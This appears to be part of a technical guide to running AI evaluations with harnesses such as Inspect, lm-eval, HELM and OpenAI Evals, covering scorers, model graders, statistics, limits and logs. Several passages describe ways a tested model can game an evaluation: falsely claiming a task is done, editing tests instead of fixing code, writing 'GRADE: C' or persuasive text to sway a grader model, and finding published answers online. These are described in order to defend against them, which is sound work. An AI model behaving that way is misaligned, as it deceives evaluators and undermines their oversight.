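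| Harness | Agent support in mid-2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | No agent loop among its standard requests | Standard requests still use prepared text |
| HELM | One finished prompt for each request | No new software features since maintenance mode began in June |
| OpenAI Evals | Custom loops inside completion functions or solvers | OpenAI's description includes tool-using agents; little recorded development |
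| Inspect | Tool loop, custom agents, local and Docker environments | `react()`, outside agents, approval, and cloud and virtual-machine sandboxes |

A developer could still test an agent with lm-eval by placing it behind a web service that accepts a prompt and returns a final answer. The harness would then treat the agent as a model. This might be enough for a score, but there would be no record of the agent's commands unless the service kept one, and the developer would have to isolate the agent themselves.

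A research team can also use Inspect alongside another harness. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models, mainly with OpenCompass, an open-source harness from the OpenMMLab team. The lab used OpenCompass for coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. It used Inspect for its two agent benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 practical questions that often require web research and files, and USACO, which has 307 programming problems from a computing olympiad.

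This division let the lab reuse existing results from the OpenCompass leaderboard and run the agent tests in separate Docker containers managed by Inspect. The lab considered Inspect particularly suitable for agents because it supports tools, files and multi-step tasks. Because the lab didn't run the same agent tests in both harnesses, the study reflects one experienced team's preference and doesn't measure how much the choice affected the scores.

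The lab used Inspect's ReAct agent with a limit of 75 messages, enough for about 36 commands at one per message. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 61.2% on GAIA and 62.9% on USACO. Surprisingly, with reasoning turned on, Qwen-3-32B solved 17.3% of the USACO problems while the smaller Qwen-3-8B solved 34.5%, although the larger model did slightly better on LiveCodeBench, an ordinary coding test. The agent loop or the message limit may have hurt the larger model, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

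Shanghai AI Lab used Pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of five tries succeeds. A model with a 30% chance on each independent try would have an 83.2% chance of solving the problem under this rule. However, the lab is inconsistent about where it applied the rule. In one passage it gives Pass@5 for the agent benchmarks in general, and in another it gives Pass@5 for GAIA but Pass@1, a single try, for USACO. Until the lab clarifies this, nobody can safely compare its USACO scores with single-try results.

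## Scoring answers and stating the uncertainty

A run produces a reply to each question or, in an agent test, the final state of the machine the agent worked on. The scorer grades each one, and metrics combine the grades into a result such as 70% accuracy. Both steps can introduce errors unrelated to the model's ability.

### From a reply to a score

In Inspect, a scorer is a Python function that receives the `TaskState`, which contains the model's reply, and the target. This one, a shortened version of an example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers*, takes the last number in the reply and accepts it if it is within 1% of the target:

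```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def within_one_percent():
    async def score(state, target):
        reply = state.output.completion
        found = re.findall(r"-?\d+(?:\.\d+)?", reply)
        if not found:
            return Score(value=INCORRECT, explanation=reply)
        goal = float(target.text)
        close = abs(float(found[-1]) - goal) <= 0.01 * abs(goal)
        grade = CORRECT if close else INCORRECT
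        return Score(value=grade, answer=found[-1], explanation=reply)
    return score
```

The `value` is the grade, the `answer` is the text the scorer extracted from the reply, and the `explanation` here holds the whole reply. The metrics use only the value, but the other two fields let a reader check the grade later. Inspect converts "correct" to 1, "partly correct" to 0.5, and "incorrect" and "no answer" to 0. The `accuracy()` metric averages these numbers, and `stderr()` calculates the standard error. A task's author can replace both metrics.

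The example's question is 18 × 7, so the target is 126. The scorer accepts "18 × 7 = 126" but rejects "126, the same as 7 × 18", because the last number is 18. It also accepts 125, which is wrong but within 1% of the target. A tolerance like this suits measurements better than arithmetic.

### Matching text, letters and formulas

Inspect's built-in text scorers have similar gaps. The rules in this table come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* and its reference pages:

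| Scorer | What it accepts | A reply it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `includes()` | The target anywhere in the reply | "Never use bcrypt" counts as correct if the target is "bcrypt" |
| `match()` | The target at the end of the reply | "Paris is the capital of France" counts as incorrect if the target is "Paris" |
| `match(numeric=True)` | The same number, ignoring commas and currency symbols | "60%" counts as incorrect if the target is 60 |
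| `exact()` | A reply that consists only of the target | "The answer is Paris" counts as incorrect if the target is "Paris" |

The percent sign is a deliberate exception, because 60% could mean either 60 or 0.6. An author can accept both forms by listing both as targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* recommends checking samples marked incorrect for scoring mistakes, such as treating "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers.

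Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems because the `choice()` scorer, used with the `multiple_choice()` solver, only has to read a letter. But guessing can raise the score. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest scores about 70%.

Formulas are harder to compare than letters because the same expression can be written in different ways. In a maths example from Inspect's tutorial, the target might be `2x+3` and the model's answer `3+2x`. The scorer finds the line that begins with "ANSWER:" and asks a model whether the two expressions are equivalent. It accepts only the word "yes", ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces, so a correct answer is marked wrong if the grader replies "Yes." with a full stop. The prompt asks for no additional symbols, but a grader may not always follow that instruction.

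Inspect also has a `math()` scorer, which compares expressions with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and doesn't call a model. It counts an answer as incorrect if parsing exceeds a time limit. The UK AI Security Institute notes that parsing takes longer on a busy computer, so a complicated but correct answer could fail during a large run and pass during a small one.

An evaluator can combine these methods with `cascade()`, which tries cheap scorers first and calls a grader model only if none of them accepts the answer. This saves money, but the cheap scorers must never accept a wrong answer, because no later scorer will check it.

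In lm-eval, extracting the answer is a separate step called filtering. A task can have several filters, each with its own reported result. The lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* gives an example with two, "strict-match" and "flexible-match". The strict filter looks for "The answer is" followed by a number, and the flexible one compares the whole reply with the target, ignoring capitalization. Despite the filters' names, "The answer is 42" passes only the strict one, and a bare "42" passes only the flexible one. A published score should therefore name its filter.

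The task's author should also name the metric. According to the same guide, tests with written answers have no default metric, but the lm-evaluation-harness beginner's tutorial gives `exact_match` as the default.

OpenAI Evals offers the templates `match`, `includes` and `fuzzyMatch` for answers that vary little, and model-graded templates for answers that vary more. OpenAI (2024) described both kinds in March 2024, two months before Inspect's release.

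### Checking what an agent did

An agent can claim to have finished a job without doing it, so an Inspect scorer can examine the sandbox as well as the reply. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Multiple Scorers*, the agent has to create a file called `hello-world.txt`. The scorer tries to read the file and returns 1 if it exists and 0 if it doesn't.

An empty file would pass this test. The scorer can check a programming task more thoroughly by running the project's tests in the sandbox, but an agent with access to those tests might edit them instead of fixing the program. Copying in fresh tests after the agent stops would prevent that particular form of cheating.

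### When a model does the grading

For open-ended answers, Inspect's `model_graded_qa()` sends a grader model the question, the reply and the target. The grader reasons about the reply and ends with `GRADE: C` for correct or `GRADE: I` for incorrect. By default, it receives only the original question and the final reply from a dialogue, so an evaluator has to set `include_history` for it to judge the whole dialogue.

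According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, Inspect uses the grader named in the scorer, or the one assigned to the `grader` role if the scorer names none, and if neither is set, the tested model grades itself. The tutorial's cybersecurity test doesn't name a grader in its code, but the command beside it assigns the role to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The documentation's SimpleQA example, a test of short factual questions, doesn't set a grader in either place, so anyone who copies it will have the tested model grade its own answers.

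This default is risky for comparisons because each model then has a different grader. Suppose two models each answer 140 of 200 questions correctly and, when grading, recognise all their correct answers. The first wrongly accepts 5% of its incorrect answers, and the second accepts 25%. They score 71.5% and 77.5%, a six-point gap despite equal ability. More questions wouldn't remove the gap, since each model would keep accepting incorrect answers at its own rate.

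The grader compares each answer with the target, which probably limits this problem for short factual answers. Grading advice and essays depends more on its judgement. OpenAI recommends using a different model as the grader and checking its grades against human ones before a large run. Inspect users can write `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` in the scorer, which stops the run with an error if nobody has named a grader. Every model in a ranking should have the same grader, preferably one that isn't in the ranking.

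In OpenAI's own example, a model writes database queries and the grader judges each query by reading it. OpenAI warns that the grader may reject correct queries or accept incorrect ones. Running the queries on a test database would be a more direct check.

A model under test could also try to influence its grade by writing `GRADE: C` in its reply. Inspect uses the last grade in the grader's output, so the grader can quote that text without changing the result. Inspect also alters any text in the reply that imitates the markers around the data in the grading prompt. These measures stop some simple attacks, but a reply might still persuade the grader with ordinary arguments.

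A grader model may also pass a borderline answer on one run and fail it on the next, because many providers set the temperature above 0 by default. The UK AI Security Institute suggests a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed where the provider allows them, although some variation may remain.

A panel of graders can also score the answers. With three graders, at least two have to give the same grade, or the sample gets no score. Inspect can measure the graders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A high alpha doesn't show that the grades are right, because models can share a mistaken preference.

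The other harnesses also support model grading, but lm-evaluation-harness requires more work from evaluation authors. Its *Custom Scorers* includes a judge model as an example of a scorer that they write themselves in Python.

### Grades that go missing

Sometimes a grader's reply contains no readable grade. Suppose a grader marks 140 of 200 answers correct and 50 incorrect, and gives no readable grade for the other 10. Inspect now leaves those 10 out, so the accuracy is 140 out of 190, or 73.7%. The code shown in the UK AI Security Institute's early documentation counted unreadable grades as incorrect, which would give 70%. The simplified grader in the current guide to custom scorers still does this, so evaluators who start from that code get the lower figure.

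An unreadable answer from the tested model, by contrast, counts as wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between failures in the grader's output and failures in the tested model's output. The grader is part of the measurement method, so its failures shouldn't lower the tested model's score.

Leaving out samples with missing grades is sensible, but it works best when missing grades are rare and random. If graders mostly fail on long or difficult replies, leaving those replies out makes the test easier. Inspect records how many samples it scored and how many it couldn't, and a research team should publish both numbers. With several epochs, these counts can miss grading failures, because a sample with one correct answer and one missing grade averages to 1.0 and counts as scored.

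### What accuracy leaves out

Two models can both score 70% even though one is about 70% confident in each answer and the other is 99% confident even when it is wrong. HELM's calibration metric would distinguish them. HELM also measured robustness and fairness by changing the questions, for example by adding typing errors or altering the dialect, and recording the model's worst-case accuracy.

Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, but with large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories. Its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team altered the text. Calibration was even less predictable from accuracy, as more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA.

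An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Meta's OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, predicted a set of tweets better than the other models tested, but it did worse on tweets in African American English (2.114 bits per byte) than on those in White English (1.506; lower is better).

In Inspect, a scorer can return several values for one reply, such as whether it is correct and whether it is short enough. An evaluator could reproduce much of HELM's approach this way, but would have to choose and program the extra measures. HELM has a preselected set of measures and applies them across its core scenarios wherever possible, so it is better at revealing weaknesses that a test's author hadn't thought of.

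Accuracy also doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, because Inspect counts both as 0. If the scorer gives refusals their own label, the `frequency()` metric can report how many there were, which is especially useful in safety tests.

### Is 76% better than 70%?

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. Its accuracy is 70%, and the standard error is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

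A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 63.6% to 76.4%. A second model gets 76% on 200 different questions of the same kind, with a standard error of 3.0 points. For separate sets of questions, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, combine the two errors as follows:

√(3.2² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.4 points

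The six-point difference is about 1.35 times this combined error. Its 95% interval runs from about -2.7 to 14.7 points, so the second model may well be better, but the test doesn't establish that it is.

The comparison becomes more precise if both models answer the same 200 questions. An evaluator can then calculate the difference on each question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. The standard error depends on how often only one model is right:

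| Only the first model is right | Only the second is right | Difference | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions | 20 questions | 6 points | 2.6 points | 2.3 |
| 24 questions | 36 questions | 6 points | 3.9 points | 1.6 |

The totals are 140 and 152 correct answers in both rows, but only the first row gives fairly strong evidence that the second model is better. A leaderboard that reports only average scores can't show which row applies. The evaluator needs the score for each question. If the models answered the same questions, paired analysis is nearly always worth the small extra effort.

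Abbas and colleagues maintain the Inspect Evals collection. Before accepting a new test, they compare its results with those of the original implementation and investigate differences of more than five points. Contributors often run only part of the dataset to save money, which makes it easy for chance to distort the comparison. With 40 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, a correct implementation would score more than five points away from 70% about 40% of the time, and a faulty one could pass by luck.

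When a model gets everything wrong, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. For a model that solves none of 20 dangerous tasks, Inspect's `ci_wilson()` metric instead gives an interval from 0% to about 16%, so the model might still succeed on one task in ten. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends this interval for results that are either right or wrong, but evaluation authors have to add it themselves.

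### Five epochs and groups of questions

Running 200 questions five times produces 1,000 answers. Treating them as independent would reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.4. That is usually too small, because repeating a question shows how much the model's answers to it vary but provides no information about other questions.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the other 50. The average is 70%. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness of each answer, and only the second part shrinks with more epochs:

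| Epochs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.4 points |

Here the first five epochs help a little and the next five hardly at all. To decide how many are enough, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions for 10 epochs and measure both the randomness of the answers and the variation between questions. They stop adding epochs when the first, divided by the number of epochs, is much smaller than the second, because the money is then better spent on new questions.

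Inspect averages each question's scores across epochs (repeated runs) before it calculates the metrics, so with 200 questions and five epochs, the standard error is based on 200 results. The option `--no-epochs-reducer` turns off this averaging, and the ordinary standard error then treats all 1,000 answers as independent. Users can also choose a different way to combine the epochs. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, its expected score over five epochs is 60% with averaging, about 68% if the most common result counts and 99% if the best one does.

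A task in lm-eval can also repeat each question, but by default the harness scores only the first answer. If a task sets `repeats: 64` and leaves the other settings at their defaults, the model generates 63 answers per question that don't affect the score.

Questions can also depend on each other. A reading test might have 40 passages with five questions each, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. If the five answers are always right or wrong together, the test has only 40 independent results, and the standard error at 70% is 7.2 points instead of 3.2. Clustered standard errors account for this dependence. Inspect doesn't identify related questions automatically, so the evaluation's author has to record the passage in each sample's metadata and name that field with `stderr(cluster="passage")`. Inspect has supported this since 14 February 2025, according to a copy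 of its *CHANGELOG.md*.

Most of Inspect's built-in scorers report a standard error by default. In the early documentation, they estimated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much their averages vary. lm-evaluation-harness also reports standard errors with its final results, according to its *Concepts & Architecture* document. HELM calculates the metrics listed in the run specification, and the example registry entry for OpenAI Evals lists only accuracy.

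### Scoring a finished run again

If a scorer turns out to be faulty, an Inspect user doesn't have to run the whole test again. The log contains the model's replies, and `inspect score` can apply a new scorer to them:

```bash
inspect score ./logs/security_guide.eval --scorer match -S location=any
```

Rescoring doesn't call the tested model again unless it is also the grader. The user still pays for any grader model, but this usually costs much less than repeating a long agent test. Evaluators can also start a run with `--no-score` and grade it later, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* recommends while a scorer is under development.

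The same method can test the graders. A short Python script can score one log with four different grader models, and since the replies are identical, any difference in the results comes from the grading. An evaluator can also have people grade 100 of the replies and load their grades from a file with `precomputed_scores()`. Comparing these with a grader model's grades for the same replies gives an estimate of the model's error rate.

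By default, Inspect saves the new scores beside the old ones in a separate log file. According to the early documentation, `inspect score` overwrote the original file unless the user told it not to. The newer default is safer because overwriting lets someone try several scorers and keep only the highest result, with no record of the others.

Rescoring can use only what the log contains. It can't show how the model would have answered a different prompt, and a scorer that reads files from the sandbox generally can't run after Inspect has removed the container. HELM's developers published all the prompts and replies from their original evaluation, so other researchers could apply their own metrics without paying for the 17 million queries again.

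## Running large evaluations: parallel calls, retries and limits

A test with 1,000 samples takes about 5.6 hours if each sample takes 20 seconds and the harness runs them one at a time. The evaluator's computer is idle for most of that time, waiting for replies from a model that runs on the provider's machines. With ten samples running at once, the same test takes about 33 minutes.

### Using the waiting time

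Inspect runs samples asynchronously, so one process can keep many requests open while it waits for replies. This only works if none of the code blocks the process. Python's common `requests` library blocks it during each call, so a custom tool that uses `requests` holds up every other sample. AISI's *Parallelism* recommends using the asynchronous client in `httpx` instead.

Providers reject requests that exceed a customer's rate limit, so Inspect adjusts to what each provider accepts. It starts with 20 connections per model and increases the number quickly until the provider rejects a request for exceeding the limit. It then cuts the number by a fifth and raises it again in steps of 5%, up to a default maximum of 100. A server fault pauses the increase but doesn't reduce the number, because sending fewer requests wouldn't fix an outage. Each model has its own limit, so testing three models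 together takes about as long as testing the slowest one alone.

By default, Inspect retries a rejected request indefinitely, with longer and longer waits. According to AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the wait reaches 25 minutes by the tenth request. An overnight run can therefore look frozen when it is only waiting for a provider to recover.

Agents also need sandboxes, which use the evaluator's own processors and memory. By default, Inspect runs at most two Docker containers per processor, so a machine with 16 processors runs 32 agents at once even if the provider would accept 100 requests. An agent doesn't use its model connection while a command is running, so AISI recommends allowing more samples than connections when testing agents. But Inspect then saves finished samples less often, so an interruption can lose more work.

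Running requests in parallel can also cause errors. Until a release on 6 October 2026, concurrent requests through the Hugging Face provider could run with the first request's model and settings, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Someone comparing two temperatures in parallel could have received both sets of answers at the same temperature, without being able to tell from the scores.

### Batches, threads and stored requests

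lm-eval's traditional workload is an open model on the evaluator's own graphics processors, where there is no remote reply to wait for. The harness groups prompts of similar length into batches, and the processor computes each batch together. For log-probability tests on a local model, this is probably the best of the four designs. lm-eval can also send several requests at once to a web service, but the user has to set the number.

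OpenAI Evals uses a pool of threads, ten by default, each of which handles one sample at a time. This is enough for short questions to a remote model. HELM also uses threads, and it stores every request and reply on disk, so a repeated run sends only new requests to the model. This suits large fixed comparisons, where a research team may rerun thousands of identical prompts after fixing a metric.

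Inspect's design is most useful for long agent tests, where samples alternate between waiting for the model and running commands. Any of the four frameworks would finish 200 multiple-choice questions soon enough.

### Caching, eval sets and checkpoints

Inspect can also reuse replies, but the evaluator has to turn caching on. A stored reply expires after a week by default. Inspect looks up replies partly by model name, so when a provider moves a name such as `gpt-5.5` to a newer version, Inspect can still reuse the old version's replies. Suppose an evaluator runs half the questions on Monday, the provider updates the model on Wednesday, and the evaluator runs the full set on Friday. Friday's score then combines answers from both versions under one name. Using a dated name, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, avoids this.

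For a large group of tests, `inspect eval-set` runs every combination of task and model and retries the tasks that fail, up to ten times by default. It keeps the finished samples, so a task that stopped after 900 of 1,000 samples only has to run the last 100. The user can repeat the same command later, or add a model or more epochs, and Inspect runs only what is missing. In mid-2024, Inspect already kept finished samples, but users following AISI's *Eval Suites* had to write their own script for repeated retries.

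Inspect matches samples by ID to reuse them in a retry. If the dataset has no IDs, Inspect numbers the samples in order, so the same ID can refer to a different question if the order changes between runs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are finished and the evaluator's code shuffles the file before the retry. Inspect keeps the 600 results and runs whichever questions now have the other 400 numbers. On average, 240 of those already have a result, so the final score counts 240 questions twice and leaves out another 240. Inspect detects its own `shuffle()` method and reruns everything, but AISI's *Eval Sets* warns that it can't detect other kinds of shuffling. Giving every sample an explicit ID solves the problem.

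Keeping finished samples doesn't help much when a single long sample crashes after nine hours. Inspect can therefore save checkpoints within a sample, by default every 500,000 tokens once the user adds `--checkpoint`, according to AISI's *inspect eval-retry*. A checkpoint contains the sample's state and selected sandbox files, normally those in the home directory. An agent may have to restart any server it had started, because the saved files don't include running programs.

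The agent's own code also has to support checkpoints. METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, a guide to its system for running Inspect evaluations, says that most current agents don't, and that without this support Inspect saves nothing, regardless of the settings. This is worth testing with a deliberate interruption before an expensive run.

### What each limit counts

An agent can repeat the same failed command for hours, so evaluators usually set at least one limit:

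| Limit | What it counts | A complication |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Every message in the conversation | Tool results count too |
| Turns | Calls to the model | One turn may use far more tokens than another |
| Tokens | By default, all text the model reads and writes | The agent sends the conversation again with each call |
| Time | Time on the clock | Includes waiting for a busy provider |
| Working time | Time on the clock minus most waiting | Can miss some work, so it needs a time limit as a backstop |
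| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their prices | A price change alters how much work the limit allows |

When a sample reaches one of these limits, Inspect ends it without an error and scores whatever answer is there. AISI's *Setting Limits* notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". A time limit can therefore lower a model's score because of problems with its provider's service. With a 15-minute limit, a sample could run out of time during a single wait to retry a request.

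The effect of a token limit depends heavily on which tokens it counts. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the agent sends the whole conversation with every call. Total input reaches about 0.9 million tokens after 30 rounds and about 3.7 million after 60, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the input. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports this kind of growth in a benchmark of scientific judgement, where raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

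Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached, so a limit on total tokens doesn't track cost well. Inspect can instead count only output tokens, or use a formula such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts a cached input token as a tenth of a new one and an output token as two new input tokens. Inspect's formulas can't reproduce this exactly because they combine cached and new input, but a cost limit can, since the user enters a separate price for each.

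### AISI's study of larger budgets

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* presented evidence that larger token budgets now affect evaluation results more than they used to. Evaluators had set limits to keep tests affordable and assumed that more budget would change little. The institute explains that this was often true until recently, because many models got stuck early and used the extra tokens without solving more tasks.

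The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All the models used the same ReAct agent in Inspect, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. Each model made five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned whether each submission was correct or, on the medical test, received a partial score. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 times in either condition.

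AISI added results from two sets of cybersecurity tests, run earlier with a similar method and even larger limits:

| Test | Budget per run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | From 1 to 10 million tokens | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | From 1 to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | Up to 10 million | No further gain beyond the usual budget |
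| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | Up to 50 million | About 8% of tasks were solved only at 10 million or more |
| The Last Ones (a 32-step network attack) | Up to 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million |

AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% and 22% are percentage points, or which feedback condition they come from. The feedback condition matters because repeated attempts with feedback can raise a score even without a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The sizes of the gains therefore apply to this way of running the tests. The finding that small budgets hide some abilities is better supported, since the pattern appeared on several benchmarks.

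Low token limits also lead evaluators to underestimate progress. On the capture-the-flag tasks, AISI estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model could complete at least 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The tokens needed for a task grew roughly in line with human working time, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend in task length for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

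### Choosing and reporting a limit

If the limit is low, you can't tell from a single score whether a model submitted wrong answers or ran out of tokens. For a safety test, the limit should ideally be high enough that raising it further no longer raises the score. If that is too expensive, the result is only a lower bound on what the agent could do under the same method.

Five runs of 71 capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens each could use 17.75 billion tokens per model. At the example prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Inspect's documentation, these would cost $35,500 if they were all new input, or $1,775 if they were all cached input. The actual bill would also include output tokens, which cost more, but runs that find the flag early would use fewer tokens. AISI has released optstop, a tool that spends more on tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those with precise or stable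 estimates.

One run with a high cost limit can replace several runs with lower limits. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran security agents in Inspect with a cost limit and then calculated how many tasks they had solved at every lower cost. This works because the agents had no information about their budget. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the agents could check their remaining tokens and time, which may change how they behave when little is left. A test of that kind needs a separate run for each limit.

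A published result should include a curve of score against budget, the type of limit, and how many samples reached it. It should also include actual use, because a limit is only a maximum. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore reports its models' token use and dollar cost along with their accuracy. Evaluators comparing models should give them all the same budgets.

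### Errors and retries that change the score

Inspect treats a crash differently from a limit. By default, one sample error stops the whole task, but setting `fail_on_error=0.1` allows errors in up to 10% of samples. Inspect leaves those samples unscored. If 10 of 100 samples crash and the model solves 54 of the other 90, the reported accuracy is 60%, but it would be 54% if the crashes counted as failures. Leaving out crashed samples can make the test easier, because long, difficult samples have more time to crash.

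An evaluator can instead use `--score-on-error` to score a crashed sample on whatever the agent had done before the crash. This makes sense if the agent caused the crash, but rerunning the sample is fairer if the evaluator's network failed.

Retries can raise a score as well. Suppose an agent solves half its tasks, and a bug crashes half of its unsuccessful runs. Counting crashes as failures gives 50%. If Inspect retries each crashed sample until it finishes, the expected score is about 67%, because Inspect retries only unsuccessful runs. AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about this effect and recommends checking whether retried samples have different results from the rest.

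The evidence for these problems is in different parts of the output:

| What happened | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| Inspect dropped samples after errors | A warning in the terminal and the log viewer, and the errors on the samples |
| Inspect retried a sample | The sample's `error_retries` field |
| A reply came from the cache | The `cache` field on the model call |
| A sample used up its token limit | The sample's `token_limit` and `token_limit_usage` fields |

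None of this appears in the accuracy figure. An eval set also deletes the logs of failed attempts once a task succeeds, so an evaluator who wants to study those failures has to start the run with `--no-retry-cleanup`.

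## Recording runs and reading them: logs and the viewer

Inspect writes a log file for every task it runs, even if the run crashes or the user stops it. The accuracy shown in the terminal is only a small part of this file. Blocked prompts, retries and unreadable grades can all affect the accuracy, and the evaluator has to open the log to find them.

### What an Inspect log contains

These are the main parts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*:

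| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `status` | `started`, `success` or `error` |
| `eval` | The task, the model, the time and other details of the run |
| `plan` | The solvers and the generation settings |
| `samples` | Each sample's input, target, output, messages, events and scores |
| `results` | The metrics |
| `reductions` | Each sample's combined score, if there were several epochs |
| `stats` | Input and output tokens |
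| `error` | The error that ended the run, if there was one |

A status of `success` only means that the run finished. The model may still have got every question wrong.

The log of each sample contains messages, which are the conversation, and events, which are a longer, timestamped record of each model call, tool call and other step. Reading the messages is usually enough. The events help when timing matters, for instance if a command hung for ten minutes before the sample reached its time limit.

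The settings in `plan` can differ from what the provider received, because Inspect translates every request. For example, if an evaluator asked Kimi K3 for low reasoning effort, Inspect sent "max" instead, and the raw request should contain that value. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. Adding `--log-model-api` keeps them all but makes the log file larger.

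Inspect writes logs in two formats. A `.json` file is plain text, while an `.eval` file, the default since version 0.3.46, is usually about an eighth of the size and lets the viewer load one sample without reading the rest. Long agent runs used to produce huge logs because the record of each model call repeated the conversation so far. If each of 100 calls added one message, the log stored 5,050 messages instead of 100. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once. The developers estimate that this change and better compression made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

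A log can take up several gigabytes, so Inspect's Python functions can read just the header, a short summary of each sample, or one full sample at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* describes `samples_df()`, `messages_df()` and `events_df()`, which turn a folder of logs into tables with one row per sample, message or event.

Evaluators sometimes need to correct a log, for example after finding a grader's mistake. The `edit_score()` function changes a score, recalculates the metrics and keeps the old value, and the editor can add their name and reason. But somebody can also change the log directly in Python and save it with `write_eval_log()`, without recording the old value or who changed it. A research team that needs reliable evidence should keep the original file where its evaluators can't overwrite it.

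### From the summary to a published copy

The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a web browser. The main page shows the overall accuracy and a table with each sample's input, target, answer and score. Clicking a sample opens its conversation, including the tool calls and any reasoning the provider returned. Other tabs show how the scorer reached its grade and list extra data, such as the web addresses a search tool visited. An information panel lists the dataset, solver, scorer, token use and the revision of the task's code.

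Readers can filter the table to show only incorrect answers, or sort it so that each question's epochs appear together. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a model gets a question wrong in the first epoch because it had trouble writing a valid function call. An average over the epochs would show only that the model was inconsistent.

To share the results, an evaluator can make a static copy:

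```bash
inspect view bundle --log-dir logs --output-dir logs-www
```

The new folder contains the viewer and the logs, and most web servers can host it. People can then read the transcripts without installing Inspect. In charts made with Inspect Viz, Meridian Labs' charting library, each point can link to the sample or message behind it.

The published logs also contain the questions and targets. Inspect adds a robots.txt file to discourage search engines from indexing them, but crawlers only read that file at the root of a website. If the flags or answers become searchable, a later agent with web access could find them, so publishing full logs is safer for tests that the team no longer plans to use.

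### Two scores of 0

Suppose a capture-the-flag challenge has an encrypted file and a note with a clue to the password. An evaluator runs it once, rebuilds the container a month later and runs it again. Both runs score 0:

| Log entry | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Status | `success` | `success` |
| Score | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Early tool calls | The model finds the file and the note | The model finds the file and the note |
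| Result of the decryption command | "bad decrypt" | "openssl: command not found" |
| What the model does next | It tries three passwords and ignores the clue | It tries to install `openssl`, but the container has no internet access |
| Submitted answer | An invented flag | An invented flag |

Both runs have the same entry in a table of scores, but the tool results show how they differ. In the first run, the tools worked and the model missed the clue. In the second, the new container lacked a program that the old one had.

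The second run may still be valid, because a skilled agent might decrypt the file with Python. The evaluator can check by running a known solution in the same container. If the solution fails too, the score doesn't measure the model's ability.

A short script can look for this error in every sample:

```python
from inspect_ai.log import read_eval_log_samples

for sample in read_eval_log_samples("logs/ctf.eval"):
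    hits = sum(
        "command not found" in message.text
        for message in sample.messages
        if message.role == "tool"
    )
    print(sample.id, sample.epoch, hits)
```

A count above zero is a reason to read the transcript, since models also mistype commands.

A score of 0 can also come from the scorer. If a model solves a problem in the UK AI Security Institute's mathematics example but leaves out the required "ANSWER:" line, the log shows the grade "incorrect" and the explanation "No answer", with no extracted answer. The log's messages still include the model's reply, so a reader can see that the solution was right.

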